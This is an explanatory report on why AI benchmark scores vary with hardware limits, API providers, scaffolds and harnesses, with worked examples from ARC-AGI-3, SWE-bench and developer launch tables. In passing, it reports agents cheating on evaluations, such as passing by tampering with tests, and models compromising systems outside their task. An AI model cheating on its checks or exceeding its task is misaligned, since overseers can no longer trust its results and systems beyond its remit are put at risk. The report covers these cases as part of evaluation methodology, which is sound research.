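When an agent installs software and runs programs, its score also depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports one Claude model's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for memory and processor use. The strictest setting ended a run as soon as it exceeded the resources the benchmark recommends for that task, and the loosest had no limit. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

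Tripling the recommended resources reduced infrastructure failures from 5.8% of runs to 2.1%, but the score did not clearly change, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Increasing resources further raised the score by almost 4 points, while infrastructure failures fell by only another 1.6 percentage points. The model could now solve tasks it could not solve before, for example by installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

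Generous resource limits make the test more reliable but also easier, and more so for some models than for others. In one task about fitting a statistical model, some models begin by installing the usual data science packages. Under a tight limit, the computer runs out of memory before they write any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs far less memory. Anthropic found that extra resources helped all the Claude models it tried, but by different amounts. It did not rigorously test models from other companies.

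The effect depends on how much computing the tasks need. On 227 problems from SWE-bench, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads under 3 points on agent leaderboards until the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. It has also seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the service running the model slows when busy, but it has not measured this.

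### API providers

Many evaluators send their prompts through an API to a provider, a company that hosts the model. An open model may have a dozen or more providers. Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else constant and averaging four runs. Every model's score depended on the provider. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with the best of 15 providers and below 40% with the worst, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

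The causes were mostly faults in the providers' service. Some rejected requests when too many arrived, returned empty answers, or cut answers off at a lower token limit than they advertised. One provider did not correctly receive the reasoning setting for gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

A careful evaluator would not report a score below 40% for GLM-4.6. Epoch was comparing providers, so it counted a request that still failed after three retries as a wrong answer. For its published scores, it tries to make sure no errors remain. Truncated answers are a bigger risk than outright errors because they look like the model's own mistakes.

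The interface can change a score even when the provider is reliable. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer-service test, between its own interface and the standard one that most companies support. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface.

These faults can distort rankings because they affect some models more than others. Epoch found that providers served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. An evaluator who tests an open model in its first week may therefore rank it too low against older models and against commercial models that their developers host.

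### The same benchmark in different software

Evaluators may run different tests under the same benchmark name. In a joint exercise in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested one model on the same school mathematics benchmark and got different results. They traced the difference to token limits and to the code that extracted the answers, according to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

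Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, measured how often such choices make two models swap places. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks of truthfulness, bias, toxicity and unnecessary refusals. They varied four things: the prompt (four versions), the temperature (three settings), the number of worked examples (0, 3 or 5) and the scoring method (two types). One method reads the answer from the text the model writes. The other compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, so the temperature doesn't matter. This gives

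4 × 3 × 3 + 4 × 3 = 48 setups

for each of four benchmarks. The fifth allows only the probability method and has 12 setups. Across all five benchmarks and three models, the grid has 3 × (4 × 48 + 12), or 612, cells.

For each pair of models, Li and colleagues counted the setups in which each model scored higher, then divided the smaller count by the total number of setups. The result is 0% if one model never loses and 50% if each model wins half the setups. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the least stable pair reached 47.9%, with the model that lost more often still scoring higher in 23 of the 48 setups. On XSTest, which measures unnecessary refusals, all six possible rankings of the three models occurred.

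The scoring method accounts for part of this. When Li and colleagues used only the probability method on TruthfulQA, the order of the three models never changed. With only written answers, the least stable pair still swapped in 36% of setups. The measure also counts any difference as a win, however small, so two nearly equal models will often swap by chance. Li and colleagues ran the models in a compressed form that fits on a consumer graphics card, and nobody has shown that frontier models would swap as often.

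They also ran one model on two of the benchmarks through three common evaluation packages, using the same nominal settings. Its scores differed by 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ, a test of social bias. The packages used different scoring methods. One compared the probabilities of the full answers, while another compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. Each package also drew its own sample of questions. Scores reported under the same benchmark name may therefore not be comparable, and these gaps don't show that one package is more accurate than another.

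### Safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks have the same problem, and one of the largest controlled experiments on test setups used them. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave 2,617 questions to six leading models from early 2026, once directly and once through each of three scaffolds. Gringras analysed 60,112 of the resulting 62,808 records after removing faulty ones, including empty answers and 2,000 records that a provider had served from an older Gemini model than the one requested. The questions tested bias, truthfulness, unnecessary or missing refusals, and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user's opinions). Gringras registered the main hypotheses and most of the analysis in advance, which left less room to choose a method that gave a striking result.

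On average, a ReAct loop and a scaffold in which a critic reviews the answer each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points. Gringras had decided beforehand to treat differences within 2 points as negligible. A "map-reduce" scaffold lowered the share by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, answers them in separate model calls and then combines the results.

Much of that drop may come from changing the questions by leaving out their answer options. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, but the model calls that worked on the parts almost never included the options. When Gringras put the options back for a sample of 200 questions, four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of their loss, while the fifth, Llama 4, recovered none.

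The averages also hid opposite effects on different models. On the sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold changed the average share of safe answers by an insignificant 0.4 points, but it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points.

In a smaller experiment with five of the models, Gringras asked the same questions with and without answer options. Removing the options raised measured safety by 19.6 points on sycophancy, 5.7 on truthfulness and 4.8 on bias, and lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 9.2. It also changed which of two models resisted sycophancy more often. GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% with the options, but Opus 4.6 led by 75.0% to 60.0% without them.

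That reversal comes from only 70 questions. Simple code graded the multiple-choice answers, while another language model judged the open ones, so we can't tell whether the models' behaviour changed or the graders differed. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, but the harm from map-reduce remained when Gringras left Opus out of the analysis. The experiment did not include tests for scheming or knowledge of dangerous weapons, so we don't know whether results on those tests depend as much on the setup.

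## Common protocols and disclosure rules

Evaluators who want comparable scores can agree on one setup, or keep their own and publish enough detail for readers to judge the differences. Several bodies have written standards of each kind, and nearly all are voluntary.

### The same setup or the best setup

*AgentHPOBench* (2026) uses a typical fixed protocol to test agents on tuning the settings of machine-learning programs. Every agent gets the same tasks, budget and number of interventions, and is scored by the same rules. A model's higher score therefore can't be due to extra work by the evaluator.

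Identical settings can affect models differently. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, found that a higher temperature lowered one agent's success rate but not another's. This is probably because only the second agent's model was restricted to its 64 most probable tokens at each step, which limited how random its output could become.

A shared scaffold can also limit a model's performance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from public leaderboards. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in a public scaffold and 72–75% in one from its developer, xAI.

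Best-effort elicitation avoids this problem, but the score depends partly on the evaluator's skill and patience. A developer might spend two months on its own model and an afternoon on a rival's, and call both results best effort. Readers of the two Grok scores can't tell how much of the gain another team could have achieved with another model.

Some evaluators approximate best effort by running each model in its developer's own agent. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) does this for commercial models but runs open ones in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold. According to the paper, its scores measure "agent-model configurations, not models alone". Any gap between a commercial and an open model could therefore come from the scaffold.

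Zhang and colleagues accept a fixed protocol, but also propose a factorial one, in which every model runs in several scaffolds. The variation in scores then splits into three parts:

total variance = variance between model averages + variance between scaffold averages + interaction

In the earlier invented example, model A scored 60% with a plain scaffold and 64% with an elaborate one, while model B scored 52% and 70%. The models average 62% and 61%, and the scaffolds average 56% and 67%. In squared percentage points, this gives

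42.75 = 0.25 + 30.25 + 12.25

The scaffold accounts for 71% of the variance and the model for less than 1%. A fixed protocol would have hidden this.

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models. Part of their evidence is that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other on SWE-bench Pro, about half of what Opus 4.5 gained from changing scaffolds. But models at the top of a leaderboard are likely to have similar scores, so comparing only those models makes the choice of model seem less important. Similarly, adding one very bad scaffold to a factorial test would inflate the share of the variation in scores attributed to the scaffold. In Liu and Han's repeated runs, changing the model altered twice as many outcomes as changing the scaffold did.

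A factorial test is the most informative but also the most expensive. With three scaffolds, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's $40,000 round of tests would cost roughly $120,000. A cheaper compromise is to report two scores for each model, one from a fixed protocol and one from best-effort elicitation, along with the hours spent on elicitation. Readers can rank models by the fixed-protocol score and use the best-effort score to estimate what a determined user could achieve.

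Reporting both also matters for tests of behaviour. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary OpenAI experiments in which a model's measured tendency to compromise systems outside its task could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI replaced its research setup with the scaffold and system prompt of a real product. The research figure would badly mislead a customer of that product, and the product figure would mislead someone worried about users who write their own scaffolds.

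### Shared software

Shared software removes some accidental differences between evaluations, but it standardizes less of the setup than people may assume. HELM usually supplies the prompt as well as the software. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard uses one harness but more than one scaffold. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another. With AISI's Inspect, the evaluator chooses the prompt, scaffold and limits, so readers who know only that an evaluation used Inspect don't know its protocol.

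Even the same recipe in the same software can give different results. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the scores with HELM's official records, question by question. On a test of factual recall, about 92% of the scores matched, which is consistent with ordinary randomness. On a reasoning test, the official records for one model contained empty answers, which scored zero, while the new run produced real answers. A third benchmark could not be compared because the order of the data had changed, so the same recipe picked different examples.

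Scores are even harder to compare when the same benchmark is run with different software. Batzner and colleagues mention an early case in which the model LLaMA 65B had two published scores, 63.7 and 48.8, on the general knowledge test MMLU. The scores differed because of the harness, the software used to run the test.

### Official guidance and joint tests

In January 2026, NIST announced the US government's draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. Compliance is voluntary. NIST took comments until the end of March. One comment, from Princeton, was that NIST should treat reliability as an objective in its own right because accuracy alone is not enough.

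The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on that draft. Its members agreed in San Diego in 2025 that a report should describe each evaluation separately and state what elicitation the evaluator did, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They did not agree on how flexible a report template should be. The network finished its first guidance document around the time of its 2026 meeting in Seoul, where members discussed the difficulties of testing agents.

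The NAAIMES network recommends that evaluators record the model version, hosting company, code version, prompts, scoring settings, and whether the model's safeguards were on. It also recommends keeping the full logs, including those of any model that graded the answers. The network does not penalize evaluators who ignore these recommendations.

The network's joint tests give some evidence on which settings matter. Nine participants, including the European Commission but not the United States, took part in the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe. In the cybersecurity part, they ran two unnamed models on two sets of hacking tasks and changed one setting at a time:

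- **Token limit.** One model reached the limit in about 81% of its failures on the harder tasks, but doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens hardly helped.
- **Attempts.** The uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.
- **Tools.** Removing the Python or command-line tool lowered success only slightly, because the agents ran one from inside the other. But on the easier tasks, removing Python increased token use 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other.
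- **Prompt.** Two more structured prompts had no clear effect.

Temperature was the only setting with a clear effect, and only on one model. Reports should still include the other settings, because one that made no difference to two models may matter a great deal for another. AISI has found large gains up to 50 million tokens with other models, and an agent that needs 120 times as many tokens without Python would fail under a tight token budget.

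### Standards for developers and outside evaluators

STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, covers what developers publish about their tests for chemical and biological risks, including how they elicited the model's abilities. AEF-1, from a group of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations, such as independence and adequate access. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) compared 15 earlier documentation and evaluation tools, including STREAM, HELM and Inspect. None combined a reporting framework with data from individual runs and a description of the benchmark.

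The European Union goes furthest towards a legal requirement. Its AI Act obliges companies to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. NAAIMES notes that the Code's third appendix requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. It also calls for state-of-the-art elicitation that keeps the risk of under-elicitation low and matches what realistic misusers could do. The appendix does not prescribe a scaffold or a token budget, so two companies could follow it and still produce scores that are hard to compare.

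Leading developers have made similar promises in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's 2024 policy committed it to test models without the safety training that might hide dangerous abilities, and to consider the scaffolds and fine-tuning available to a realistic attacker. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for testing with models that rarely refuse and with the best available scaffolds. These commitments are more about eliciting capabilities well than about making scores comparable, and the companies can revise them.

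### What a record should contain

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports that gave the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code and still couldn't tell which one to cite. They proposed a standard record for agent runs, which the harness can write automatically.

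Two easily overlooked fields in the record are the date of the run and the container digest. The date matters because a company can attach an old model name to a new model without announcing it. The digest is a code calculated from the exact contents of the container in which the agent worked. It is needed because someone can later attach an ordinary version label to different contents.

The Every Eval Ever format is for collecting existing results from papers, leaderboards and logs, so it accepts incomplete records and marks what is missing. By May 2026, its database held more than 200,000 results from 31 formats, covering 22,235 models.

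| Subject | Moghadasi and Ghaderi's record | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | No field | Source of the result, and the evaluator's relationship to the developer |
| Model | Provider, model name and run date | Developer, model name, and hosting platform or local software |
| Sampling | Temperature, output limit, seed and attempts per task | Temperature, output limit, number of samples and stop sequences |
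| Scaffold | Name, version, tools, step limit, container digest and a code for the prompt | Tools and isolated test environment, for agents |
| Grading | Grader version and whether it gives partial credit | Type and range of the score, and whether higher is better |
| Failures | Count of each type | Optional record of every answer |
| Uncertainty | No field | Standard errors and confidence intervals |

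A third template, the GRID card from Li and colleagues, is for research papers and accompanies their experiment on ranking reversals. They also tested numerical precision, which evaluators often forget to report. Compressing the models changed a score by a median of 1.7 points, but by 20.7 in the worst case.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template has no field for cheating, which is a serious omission when evaluating agents. For example, METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ in how they treat runs where the model cheated, and would seem contradictory to a reader who didn't know how each one treated them. Neither format is designed to record the setups an evaluator tried and rejected, which readers need to know to judge a best-effort score.

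Thorough disclosure is feasible. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on data analysis, reports the harness version, time limits, processor, memory, software versions and number of attempts. It also reports checks of the grader on all 109 tasks, in which the reference solution earned full marks and an agent that did nothing earned zero.

### How often evaluators publish the details

Such care is rare. Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored twelve well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how much they disclosed. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older tests averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers reported the cost of its runs or identified the exact container.

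The audit is small, and the one person who did the scoring treated compute reporting inconsistently. One of the older papers received full marks for reporting its training compute, while the SWE-bench paper received none for the same kind of information. Giving both zero would lower the older papers' average to 0.59, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

Reuel and colleagues examined about 100,000 published results. They set a modest minimum for the information needed to repeat a test. Every result should include the temperature and the output limit, and agent results should also include the harness, plan and limits. At least one required item was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. No agent result included the plan or the limits.

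Developers disclosed less than third parties. Across 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both had reported a result, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the third parties' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. The true gap may be smaller, because some details in developers' own reports may not have been entered in the database.

Batzner and colleagues found that the hosting platform is missing or unknown for 98% of results. Disclosure looks better when each of the 31 formats counts equally, with 27% of results naming the platform and 23% including the temperature, so the largest sources must be among the least informative. These figures do not independently confirm those of Reuel and colleagues, who drew their results from the same database.

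Missing details would matter less if readers could compare several reports of the same test. But Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had published a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs they examined.

### Cost, secrecy and leaked tests

Cost is a good reason to skip a factorial test but a poor reason to leave settings out of a report, because once a harness records them automatically, each further record adds almost no expense. Moghadasi and Ghaderi added automatic recording to two open-source agents with about 30 lines of code each. Disclosure can also save money, because others can reuse a well-documented result. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* estimates that reproducing the results in the Every Eval Ever database could cost up to $370,000, not counting agents, reasoning models or repeated runs.

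Commercial secrecy is a stronger objection when the prompt or scaffold is itself a product. A developer can publish a hash of the prompt, which is a short code calculated from its text. Two evaluators can then confirm that they used the same prompt without revealing it. But changing one comma produces an unrelated code, so hashes can't show how much two prompts differ. Evaluators also can't rerun the test from a hash alone.

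Publishing test details can also spoil a test or help an attacker. Once questions and answers are public, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not. Prompts that contain worked examples or hints about particular tasks carry the same risk. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends keeping part of each test set private and comparing scores on the public and private parts. For dangerous subjects, it recommends publishing a general description and sharing the sensitive details only with trusted bodies or the developer.

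Government evaluators can also keep a whole test private. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on unseen data, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Outsiders can't inspect the questions, so they have to trust the evaluator.

None of these objections explains the gaps that Reuel and colleagues found. Publishing a temperature or an output limit takes almost no effort and reveals no test answers. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements in the papers they read, and they think automatic records would help more than stricter reviewers. Leaderboard operators could speed up the adoption of such records by asking for one with every entry.

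### An example record

This invented record covers the 100 software projects after more work on the setup. The evaluator tuned it on 40 projects and made five attempts at each of the other 60. The model solved 64% on average, and the success rates of individual projects had a standard deviation of 39 points. The standard error and 95% interval are therefore

39 / √60 ≈ 5 points

64 ± 1.96 × 5 ≈ 54% to 74%

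Treating the 300 attempts as independent would give a standard error of 2.8 points, which is too small because five attempts at the same hard project are all likely to fail.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate how many small repairs the model can make honestly with good prompts and tools |
| Evaluator | Independent laboratory, with no payment from the developer |
| Model version | Model X, version of 14 October 2026, run through the developer's own service on 2–4 November; high reasoning effort, default temperature, standard safeguards on |
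| Tasks | 60 test projects, benchmark version 1.2 |
| Prompt | The bug report, followed by: "Repair the program. Do not change the tests or look for the expected results. If a test contradicts the description, stop and explain why." |
| Scaffold | Inspect's ReAct agent, with its version number; it reports the remaining tokens and summarises old messages when the context window is full |
| Tools and computer | Command line and Python; no internet; 4 processor cores and 8 GB of memory; container digest attached |
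| Budget | 2 million tokens and two hours per attempt |
| Attempts | Five per project, 300 in all; the score is the average success rate of a single attempt |
| Grader | Twelve hidden tests per project, all of which must pass; the reference repair passes and the original program fails on every project |
| Elicitation | Six setups tried on the 40 development projects in 40 working hours; the chosen one solved 70% there |
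| Treatment of cheating | A monitor screened every run, and staff read all flagged runs and 50 unflagged passes; 12 cheated passes count as failures |
| Result | Solve rate 64% (192 of 300); pass rate 68% (204 of 300) |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for the solve rate: 54% to 74%, not counting cheating that the reviewers missed |
| Fixed-protocol result | Solve rate 57% on the same projects with Inspect's default prompt and 500,000 tokens |
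| Failed runs | 84 wrong repairs, 6 out of tokens, 6 crashes |
| Cost | $1.80 per attempt on average, $540 in all |

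## Deciding whether two published scores can be compared

A reader comparing two reports usually wants to know whether the higher-scoring model is better at the work. Most reports omit some of the settings, so the reader has to judge how much the missing ones could affect the scores. The checks below run roughly from easiest to hardest, and if the scores fail one, the reader may be able to stop there.

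### Five checks and a verdict

1. **Tasks.** Confirm that both reports used the same version of the benchmark and the same subset of tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0 are different tests. CAISI ran 498 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which shifts a score by less than half a point, but Liu and Han's scores on the 45 hardest tasks can't stand beside a score on the full set.
2. **Setup.** Match the prompt, tools, scaffold, reasoning effort, token budget and number of attempts. If a setting differs, look for an experiment that measured its effect, preferably on the same benchmark and a similar model.
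3. **Cheated and failed runs.** See how each report counted cheating, crashes, refusals and timeouts. Sometimes the reader can convert one treatment into the other. If a report dropped 20 crashed runs out of 500 and the model passed 350 of the remaining 480, its 73% becomes 70% when the crashes count as failures.
4. **Evaluator.** Find out who ran each model and who chose the setup. They may be different organisations, and a score that a developer copied from a rival's report brings the rival's setup with it.
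5. **Uncertainty.** Calculate the standard error of the difference, then add an allowance for any setup differences that remain.

| Verdict | When it applies | What the reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable | The tasks and scoring match, and so do all the settings likely to matter | The higher-scoring model did better if the gap exceeds the statistical error |
| Comparable within a stated margin | Some settings differ, but there is evidence of how far they move scores | The higher-scoring model did better only if the gap exceeds the error plus the allowance |
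| Not comparable | The tasks or scoring differ and can't be converted, or an unknown setting could have a large effect | Nothing about which model is better |

Two comparable scores may still be too close to rank.

### 70% against 74%

Suppose one report gives model A 70% on a benchmark of 500 tasks, and another gives model B 74% on the same benchmark. Each model made one attempt per task. The standard error of the difference is

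√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 500) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 points

The 95% interval for B's lead over A is 4 ± 5.6 points, so B could be anywhere from 1.6 points behind A to 9.6 points ahead. Sampling noise could explain the gap even if the two setups were identical. With separate samples of this kind, it would take about 970 tasks for the 95% interval around a 4-point gap to exclude zero.

Now suppose the reports used different scaffolds, and a test on similar models found that this change moves scores by up to 3 points in either direction. Running more tasks would not reduce that error, so it is safer to add it in full, for a margin of 5.6 + 3 = 8.6 points. The scores can be compared only to within about 9 points, so a 4-point gap is too small to rank the models.

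The calculation treats the two scores as independent, as if each model had drawn its own 500 tasks. In fact both attempted the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If the reports publish results task by task, or one evaluator runs both models, the reader can analyse them in pairs:

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A solves** | 330 | 20 |
| **A fails** | 40 | 110 |

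The totals are still 350 and 370, or 70% and 74%. The 440 tasks on which the models agree cancel out, and only the 60 disagreements matter. If A alone solves b tasks and B alone solves c out of n, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (c − b)² / n) / n = √(60 − 20² / 500) / 500 ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 points

The interval narrows to between 1 and 7 points, which puts B ahead. Pairing helps less when the models succeed on different tasks. If A had solved 60 tasks that B failed, and B had solved 80 that A failed, the standard error would be 2.4 points and the interval would again include zero. Running each task several times would also help, because some disagreements come from luck in a single run.

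Pairing does not correct for differences in setup. If A and B ran in different scaffolds, the paired result is a more precise estimate of the combined effect of model and scaffold.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that makes the benchmark, compares the number of actions the agent needs with a human baseline. A score of 100% means the agent finished every level at least as efficiently as that baseline. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the model two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

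ARC Prize reports both scores for the same "semi-private" games, which it sends to the companies that host the models but does not publish. The scores differ because they were obtained with different harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the conversation when it grows long.

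OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) shows how harness settings can affect a score. The official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

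ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 points |
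| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 points |

The two headline figures are the best in their columns and come from different effort levels. ARC Prize reports single runs, so the small differences within the adapter column mean little. But the adapter scored at least 35 points higher at all six levels, which rules out luck, and it cost less each time, so a larger budget doesn't explain the gap either. The bottom row is puzzling because the model presumably had little private reasoning to preserve with reasoning switched off, yet the adapter still added 61.5 points. The handling of old messages may therefore matter more than the headlines about reasoning suggest.

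ARC Prize says the harnesses measure different things. The 62.7% score shows how Astra compares with other companies' models through one minimal interface, and the 99.9% score shows how well it plays with the memory features its developer built for it. The second score is more relevant to a software company that will use those features.

The adapter's settings are general features of OpenAI's interface for developers, and OpenAI says they do not target ARC-AGI-3. MindStudio, a software vendor, describes the adapter as tuned for Astra specifically, but the primary pages don't support that. A harness built around particular games, by contrast, may not help on unfamiliar ones. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

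The five checks give clear verdicts on several comparisons that people have made or could easily make:

| Comparison | Same games? | Same harness? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% | Yes | No | Not comparable |
| GPT-6 Astra 62.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% | Yes | Yes | Comparable |
| GPT-5.6 Sol 38.3%, Claude Opus 5 30.2% | No | No | Not comparable |

The top row's result spread widely. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had printed the result without mentioning the harness. The second row still shows a 55-point improvement, far more than noise could produce. The budget could also affect the comparison. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, and all twelve Astra runs cost more. If the cap cut an older model's run short, that model lost points, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* marks unfinished tasks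 as incorrect.

The third row compares a score on the public games with one on the semi-private games. ARC Prize expects models to score higher on the semi-private set, but in the official harness Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. No fixed correction can convert one score into the other. The Decoder also describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize accessed OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features available in Claude's interface. If it did, even the official harness did not treat the two companies' models alike.

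A score can also combine several models. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, repeated every game that scored below 80 with Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score. Their 99% is hard to compare with Astra's 99.9% because it comes from different games, two models and up to two attempts per game. They reported the score themselves, and ARC Prize did not verify it.

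A column of scores can mislead even when the evaluator labels its harnesses elsewhere. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78% under one ARC-AGI-3 heading, without naming a harness beside any of the scores.

### Reading a developer's launch table

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, three Claude models and Gemini 3.8 Flash on dozens of tests. According to the notes under the table, the scores come from several sources. OpenAI ran its own models and some of Anthropic's, took other Claude scores from a public leaderboard, and appears to have copied some from Anthropic's system card, the technical report published with a model. Each score is the model's best at any effort level.

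| Test | Scores | What the notes reveal | Verdict on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Astra 99.9%, Opus 5 30.2% | Astra ran in the harness with OpenAI's two settings | Not comparable |
| BenchCAD | Astra 95.9%, Fable 5.1 84.3% | The Claude scores reflect three modifications to the test, described in Anthropic's system card | Not comparable without the details of those modifications |
| ExploitGym | Astra 42.4%, Fable 5.1 30.4% | OpenAI removed the six-hour limit for its own models; the Fable score comes from Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards | Comparable within a margin, if OpenAI is right that the limit hardly mattered |
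| HealthBench Professional | Astra 63.4%, Fable 5.1 58.1% | OpenAI ran both and used GPT-5.4 as the grader; Opus 5 stood in when the provider refused a Fable request | Comparable within a margin that depends on how often Opus stood in |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Astra 53.3%, Fable 5 53.5% | Astra received an extra message asking for "clean, mergeable code" | Too close to rank |

The ARC-AGI-3 note is accurate but easy to misread, because it mentions that Astra's harness changed two settings but not that the other scores in the row came from the official harness. The HealthBench row has a subtler problem, which is that the grader was made by one of the competitors and might favour answers written in that developer's style. Readers can't tell from the table whether it does.

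Many rows in the table have no note, but a missing note doesn't mean the setups matched. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 57.9% to 55.8%, but the table doesn't list the scaffolds or who ran the Claude model. Blank cells shouldn't be read as zeros either. OpenAI left Fable out of three science tests because the model refused most of the questions.

Scores can change after they are published. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI had changed several figures after publishing its post. According to TNW, Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, while Fable 5.1's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few points depending on the model version, scaffold and run.

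Such changes would be less surprising if the test were small. The table doesn't state the number of FrontierMath problems, but the percentages fit a set of 41, because 40 out of 41 is 97.6% (Astra's score) and 36 out of 41 is 87.8%. Each problem would then be worth 2.4 points, and Fable's fall from 87.8% to 78% would mean four fewer correct answers.

A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The later figure of 99.9% matches the result at high effort. OpenAI may have switched to the better of two genuine scores, in line with its rule of reporting the maximum. That rule slightly favours whichever model the evaluator ran at the most effort levels. Readers who cite a launch table should record the date and time they read it.

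### Running both models again

The most reliable remedy is for one evaluator to run both models in the same setup and publish the results for each task. Epoch AI did this for SWE-bench Verified in 2026 instead of relying on the developers' own figures. Rerunning the models makes their scores comparable for that setup and allows the paired analysis.

The ranking of two models may depend on the setup as much as on the models themselves. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 by 81.2% to 70.3% with the Standard harness. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100%. ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably also with the adapter, since that is well above its Standard score. If so, the order reverses, but a gap of about 2 points between single runs so near the maximum is too small to declare a winner.

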